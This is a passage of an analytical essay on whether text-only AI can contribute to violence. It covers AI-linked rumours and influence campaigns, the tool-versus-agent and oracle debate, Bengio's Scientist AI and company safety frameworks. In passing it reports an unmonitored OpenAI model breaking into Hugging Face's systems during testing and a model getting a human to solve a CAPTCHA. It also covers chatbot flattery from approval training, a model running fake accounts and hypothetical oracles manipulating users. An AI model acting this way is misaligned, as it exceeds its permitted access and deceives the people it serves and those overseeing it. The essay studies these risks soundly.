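The most violent incident was in Ujjain, in central India. On 28 September, people threw stones at police near the Shahi Masjid, a mosque that stood partly in the way of a road-widening project. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026) reports that police used tear gas and six officers were injured. The next day, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that police blamed misleading messages and AI-made pictures and videos. Some posts falsely claimed that the authorities would demolish the whole mosque. Others compared the project with the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992, or urged people to come and stop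 the work.

The section due for removal was about 9 feet by 4, according to Prokerala's *Fresh stone pelting in Ujjain over Shahi Masjid portion demolition* (2026), so the claim about the whole mosque was badly wrong. But the dispute was real. According to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026), a court had cleared the way for the demolition 19 days earlier, and people had been protesting since Saturday, 26 September. Police have dated only one call to gather, which was posted on the 27th. That night the mosque's committee reportedly agreed to remove the section itself and the protesters went home, but the stone-throwing began a few hours later.

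The posts could have brought people back after that agreement. Nai Dunia, another Hindi newspaper, reported that short videos had told people the excavators were there and urged them to get to the mosque. It also reported that police had opened eight cases against more than 30 people. But police traced the calls for a gathering to people with Instagram accounts, who would not have needed AI to write them. The police, who had just used tear gas on residents, may also have had an interest in blaming the internet. The early reports don't connect any particular stone-thrower with an AI-made picture.

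The French example is even weaker. After protests on 17 October, a picture spread online of an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly robbed during the unrest. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) reports that detection tools indicated the picture was synthetic. It may have made people angrier with the protesters, but it can't have started the unrest, because it was presented as showing the results.

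On 24 November China's Ministry of Public Security released ten cases of AI-made rumors. *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes six of them. Two consisted mainly of words: a false report about a seizure of smuggled rare earths, and invented posts in which an entertainer seemed to announce a canceled performance. The others included a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing. Police said several of the rumors had caused public panic or disrupted public order, but the article mentions no injuries or crowds. People in China can face punishment for spreading a false rumor even if it has little effect, so the list is better evidence of which cases police pursue than of the harm AI rumors cause.

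### Influence operations

Governments and companies that run covert propaganda campaigns have also started using AI. OpenAI grades the campaigns it discovers on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. A campaign can therefore get a 6 for calling for violence even if it had no effect.

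None of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6. Some operations have reached further. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that had placed anti-American articles, written with ChatGPT, in mainstream Latin American news outlets. But nobody has shown that these articles changed what readers thought or did.

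Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to manage more than 100 fake accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like or share a post. Other software carried out those decisions. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

A refusal doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later came back with reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

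The best independent study is probably *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues. They examined DCWeekly, a pro-Russian website posing as an American news outlet, before and after it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, apparently because AI made them easier to produce. People in a survey experiment found these articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

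DCWeekly also helped spread a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. Senator Thom Tillis said that colleagues had brought up the yachts while discussing further aid. The case is much closer to the Niger letters than to a campaign nobody reads, because the story reached a few people who could vote on the aid. But the hoax also relied on forged purchase documents, which could be made without AI, and Congress approved the aid in April 2024.

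### Private conversations and unmarked text

Companies decide much of what the public learns about their chatbots. OpenAI did not mention its earlier concerns about the Tumbler Ridge shooter at a prearranged meeting with British Columbia officials the day after the shooting. It asked for a police contact the next day, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The public first learned from *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI staff had debated calling the police.

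AI companies can't see everything people do with their models. Mother Jones reported that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. Anyone can also download a capable open model and run it on their own computer, where no company keeps a log. Threat reports can include only operations that a company noticed, and a propagandist careful enough to escape notice may also be better at persuading people.

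Readers can rarely tell from a text alone that an AI wrote it. Fact-checkers can examine a picture for signs of AI, which may be one reason lists of AI incidents contain so many pictures. A short post gives them much less evidence. In 2023 OpenAI released a tool for recognizing AI-written text, which caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. If an AI had written 100 of 1,000 inflammatory posts, the tool would flag 26 of those and 81 of the human ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Detectors have improved since, but a person can still rewrite an AI's draft or copy a claim by hand. An AI could have written one of the rumors behind a recent riot without anyone finding out. The same difficulty is why the suspicions about Channel3Now remain unproven.

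Other gaps make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Lawsuits bring out the worst conversations, while logs of a chatbot calming someone down seldom reach court because there is no attack to sue over. Chail's account of remembering that his purpose was to live became public only because he was already inside the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow when he remembered it.

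## Threat models that treat an output-only AI as safe

Sarai could write to Chail but could not fire his crossbow, and many people find this kind of limit reassuring. An output-only system can't hurt anyone by itself, so every physical effect it has needs the consent of a person, who can read the text, ask someone else about it, wait a week or throw it away.

In its strongest form, this argument assumes only that refusing is easy and that serious harm usually takes several people's cooperation, not that readers are wise. A program that controls a bank account can empty it before anyone notices, but one that only makes recommendations has to persuade the account holder. There is some historical support for the argument, since the editors at Radio Rwanda refused to use the Nairobi fax and most inflammatory leaflets seem to have led to nothing.

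People can consent to act on a text without consenting to the consequences. The Hutu who said they had killed to avoid being killed thought they were defending themselves against a plot that did not exist, and the people they killed had not consented at all. Refusal is also a weaker safeguard when a system has many users. A sole operator can prevent the harm by refusing, but one user in a billion can still cause it if everyone else refuses.

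### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

An early version of this assumption appears in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an organization that feared a superintelligent AI would pursue goals disastrous for humanity. He criticized it for ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to take another.

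Karnofsky claimed that a tool would have no reason to trick its user, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. He allowed that it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. He did not claim that users would do good things with the answers. A tool working as designed would write a convincing letter for a forger who asked for one.

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought this was a different idea from his, because people who discussed oracles usually imagined an agent with its own goals, confined so that it could only give answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the problems Bostrom saw include an oracle manipulating users into asking easier questions, or changing the world to make it easier to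 predict. Even a well-behaved oracle could serve a malicious owner. So Bostrom did not think that restricting an AI to answers made it safe.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious version called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Its developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people. Bengio expects its answers to get closer to the single correct set of probabilities as computing power increases. He also wants to use it as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents.

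Bengio designed Scientist AI to prevent accidental loss of control, and he states that preventing misuse would take other measures. A user could ask it how to achieve some goal, follow its advice, report what happened and ask again. The user and the AI would then together amount to an agent, even though the AI had only answered questions.

Karnofsky and Bengio both argue that a certain kind of AI wouldn't deceive people for its own ends, but neither argues that its text couldn't contribute to a massacre. Their work therefore doesn't justify a threat model that rules out text leading to violence.

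### Will tools stay tools?

Gwern argues that people won't be content with tools because they want results, not advice. If a trading firm has a human approve every decision, and approval takes half the time, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast its software becomes. A rival that removes the human will beat it. He also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can do anything a tool can by choosing only to talk, and can also choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem.

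*Tools want to become agents* argues that when a user asks a tool AI for the best plan his resources allow, the AI itself is one of his most powerful resources. The best plan may therefore be to give the AI more to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that engineers can choose to build a docile tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is an OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out. Restricting an AI to text limits it less if it can persuade people to do what it can't do itself.

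Gwern's prediction has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents. They have also found it hard to contain them. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That model was not output-only, but the breach is a reason to distrust any threat model that relies on an unchecked assumption that a route is closed.

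None of this shows that a system that stays output-only is dangerous. Some people predicted that someone would build agents anyway to gain power. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security to stop them.

The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* also includes a reply to the worry about manipulation. One participant imagines an AI that has to rid a patient of a disease and calculates that the easiest way is to write a report so terrifying that the patient kills himself. Another answers that this AI is still behaving like an agent, because it chose its words for their effect on him, whereas a tool would work out the answer first and present it separately.

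This is a good test, and today's chatbots don't clearly pass it. Companies train them partly on whether people like their replies, which is an effect of words on readers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings was partly to blame. A commenter on Bengio's post ranks training methods by how much they depend on outcomes in the world, from learning from a company's share price over several years to learning only from scores for the output itself. A chatbot trained on users' approval falls somewhere between the two.

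### Three routes, and who intends the harm

Text can lead to harm by persuading people, by instructing them, or by reaching machines that act on it. The need for human consent gives little protection in the last two cases. Someone who asks how to build a weapon has already decided he wants one, and a trading program may sell on a headline, or a computer may run code, before any human has read it. The assumption that human consent makes an output-only AI safe is most plausible for persuasion, where a person can judge the text and refuse to act on it.

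Persuasion can still cause harm if a person uses the system to write propaganda. Refusals and account bans help against this, although a determined propagandist can switch to an open model. Persuasion can also cause harm if the system has aims of its own and manipulates its users to achieve them. There is no public record of an AI inciting violence for its own purposes, but a clever attempt would look like ordinary help, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Karnofsky's and Bengio's designs address this second danger.

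The harm may also be unintended. Nothing suggests that Sarai had a plan when it called Chail's purpose wise, or that its makers wanted it to say so. In a more peaceful example from Gwern, enough drivers following the same map program can jam the roads it sends them to. Traffic in the whole area can get worse, even though every driver consented and none was deceived.

### Predictions that make themselves true

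Even an honest forecast can cause the harm it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a solvent bank that fails because its customers expect it to.

Suppose that customers ask an AI how likely their bank is to fail this month, and that they trust the answer. If it answers 2 percent, they leave their money alone, and the chance really is 2 percent. If it answers 90 percent, most of them rush to withdraw, and the chance really is 90 percent. Write f(p) for the chance of failure after the AI has announced p. An accurate forecast is one for which

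p = f(p)

and both 2 percent and 90 percent meet this condition. Training a system to be accurate therefore gives it no reason to prefer the harmless answer. A forecast of an attack by the village across the valley could work in the same way, if it led people to arm themselves and their neighbors to respond.

Bengio proposes two remedies. The first is to ask the AI what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. In the bank example it would answer 2 percent, which would not start a run. But if the bank is shaky and the answer is 30 percent, publishing it may start one. The second is to have another copy of the system withhold predictions likely to influence events in unacceptable ways, such as by swaying an election. This should work if the questions are few and the bank's customers don't know the rule. If they know it, they may treat a refusal to answer as bad news about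 the bank.

### Which limits does AI change?

Each of the historical mechanisms had a limit, such as the number of witnesses a liar could produce. AI makes a mechanism more dangerous only if it loosens that limit.

The woman in the valley was convinced because she counted five copies of one report as five reports. People can often spot copies because they look alike, but a language model can word the same claim in a thousand ways and attribute it to a thousand invented people. It can also mislead people without anyone lying. If five neighbors ask the same chatbot about a rumor and get the same answer, they may think they have consulted five sources instead of one. AI has probably loosened this limit a lot online, though less among people who hear their news from relatives.

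False stories already spread faster than corrections before AI, so AI has made less difference to speed than one might expect. The police took 19 hours to deny the false name in Southport because they had to establish the facts and obey the law on naming suspects, and AI helps little with the law. AI may matter more in the argument that follows a denial, since a model can raise new objections within seconds and can also answer them on behalf of the police.

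In experiments, tailoring an argument to someone's age, politics and opinions made it less than half a point more persuasive. The writer of the Bugesera leaflet had to know about a local feud. An AI could write something similar for any town it knew that well, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may know more about a user's quarrels than any pamphleteer could. Nobody has measured how much difference such local or personal knowledge makes.

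Writing was rarely the hard part of propaganda. Producing the Nairobi fax took one typewriter, but spreading it took a radio station. With AI, text takes almost no effort to produce, which allows many more attempts but doesn't supply an audience. Even if five in a thousand false warnings precede a massacre, that doesn't imply 500 massacres from 100,000 warnings, because readers can't give each one as much attention as when there were only a thousand.

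A chatbot can also make checking a story take almost no effort. In Glaeser's model, this should help the shopkeeper with customers in the other group, but it may do nothing for someone who never meets anyone from that group, because she still has almost no reason to check.

AI also helps forgers imitate official style. The IAEA recognized the Niger letters as forgeries from their wrong titles and an impossible date, mistakes that a language model could help a forger avoid. A better forgery might have taken weeks longer to expose. But the war went ahead despite the quick exposure, and American analysts had spent months discussing the alleged deal without looking at the letters. In Qatar, readers believed the emir's fabricated remarks because of the website that carried them, and an output-only system can't break into a website.

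The biggest change from print to chatbots is probably in how they reach the rare reader who acts on a text. Thousands of people read Liang Fa's tract, but Hong Xiuquan, who went on to found the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, had to work out for himself how it related to his visions. A chatbot has a far larger audience than Liang had and can reply to each reader. Someone with visions like Hong's could discuss them with it every night. It might confirm his beliefs about demons or persuade him to see a doctor, and nobody knows which happens more often.

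An output-only AI doesn't supply the organized force behind the worst cases, since it has no militia or mayor and can't hold back the police. It doesn't create a history of hostility between neighbors, though it might aggravate one. Private conversations are also a poor way to create common knowledge. Fake accounts can imitate a crowd online, but someone who will riot only after 30 others do can check the street to see how many people are rioting.

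A government that already has soldiers and a radio station can also find writers, so AI would add little to what it can do. Even with state support, RTLM's broadcasts accounted for only about a tenth of participants in the Rwandan genocide, by the best estimate. A lone propagandist with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to cause a massacre like the one in Bugesera. He has a better chance of causing harm that doesn't require an army, such as moving a market or provoking a frightened official or a single unstable reader to act.

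### A hundred people in a billion

Suppose that a billion people use chatbots, and that each has a one in ten million chance of attacking someone this year because of something a chatbot wrote. The expected number of attackers is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

Among a billion people, we would expect one attacker if each person's chance of becoming one is one in a billion, and 10,000 if it is one in a hundred thousand. The estimate depends on that chance, which nobody knows.

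Experiments are far too small to measure the chance that text will lead a reader to attack someone. When an event happens to none of n people, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible probability at about 3/n. Suppose all 76,977 participants in the largest persuasion study had been followed up and none had attacked anyone. That result would have ruled out only probabilities above about one in 26,000, which would still allow about 39,000 attackers among a billion users. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take 30 million participants with no attacks among them.

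A model's success at milder forms of manipulation reveals little about its ability to incite violence. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants, for example about simulated investments or dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another.

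Crime statistics can't settle the question either. Among a billion people, there are tens of thousands of killings a year without any help from AI, and another hundred would be undetectable within the normal variation. Chatbots may also talk some people out of attacks, so they could reduce killings overall. The chance that a chatbot contributes to an attack must also depend on how the particular model replies to someone in distress and on whether the country is at peace.

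### What the safety frameworks cover

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 included persuasion, and the highest risk level in that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

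OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails.

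The size of the harm can't be the only reason to leave persuasion out of a threat model, because the Rwandan radio station RTLM may well have added tens of thousands of deaths. A better reason is that persuasion is hard to measure. The harm is also not obviously new, since radio did the same in 1994. However, OpenAI counts a harm as new if the same kind of person could not have caused it before at the same cost. One person with a laptop who achieved what used to take a radio station would qualify. A hundred separate attackers probably would not, because they would be more likely to kill hundreds of people than thousands.

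Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the removal at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused the company.

A version of the safety assumption appears in OpenAI's framework, which lists arguments a company could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model "lacks access to output channels" through which it could do so. This is reasonable for a model whose output nobody outside the laboratory can read, but a chatbot's replies are an output channel. The framework also lists safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, which OpenAI describes as two of the main sources of harm. It has no such list for harm that nobody intends, a category that includes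 Sarai's reply to Chail.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, mainly because its models were getting better at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified a new model under it.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still classes manipulation as a form of misuse, which requires a person to misuse the model. That version also introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

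King calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it covers direct interactions between people and AI. It would therefore apply to a chatbot that argues with a user, but apparently not to a forged fax that an AI writes and a radio station reads out. Most of the texts in the historical cases reached people through a similar intermediary.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought this ability was too poorly understood for it to make commitments. Its separate usage policy forbids using its models to incite violence.

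The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most powerful models should always assess, alongside biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition mentions both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so it could cover cases like RTLM and Curveball. But it refers to "strategic" distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, which fits deliberate manipulation better than an accident. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess in Europe a risk that its own framework leaves out.

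### The case for resilience

OpenAI's view that persuasion needs solutions from society would be more convincing if society were working hard on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think it isn't. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks in general and want to make it central. They don't want to rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

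These threat models also assume that human and organizational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes this argument at length. It is convincing for hospitals and law firms, which have to reorganize before they can get much out of AI. It is less reassuring about rumors, because a frightened crowd can act on one without reorganizing first.

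The historical cases nonetheless strongly support resilience. Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to join a bank run, even if they believe the rumor. An exchange stopped trading in United's shares before anyone had explained the old article. In Kayove and Mutura, mayors who called the gendarmes early limited the damage, and on 7 August 2024 police and counter-demonstrators made a published list of targets almost harmless. These measures work equally well whoever wrote the text, which is a great advantage when nobody can tell whether an AI did.

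Resilience depends on authorities wanting to stop the violence. In Bugesera, the mayor was helping to organize it and soldiers were disarming the victims, so the authorities would not have acted on a faster correction or a better alarm. The places where hateful texts have contributed to the most deaths are often like this, and advice to build stronger institutions does little to help people when those institutions are attacking them.

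Public measures probably deserve most of the effort for crowds and bank runs, but they do less about the rare dangerous reader in a private conversation with a chatbot. Neighbors and police may notice that he is dangerous, but they can't see what the chatbot is telling him. The company that runs it often can, and it can also train the model not to encourage him.
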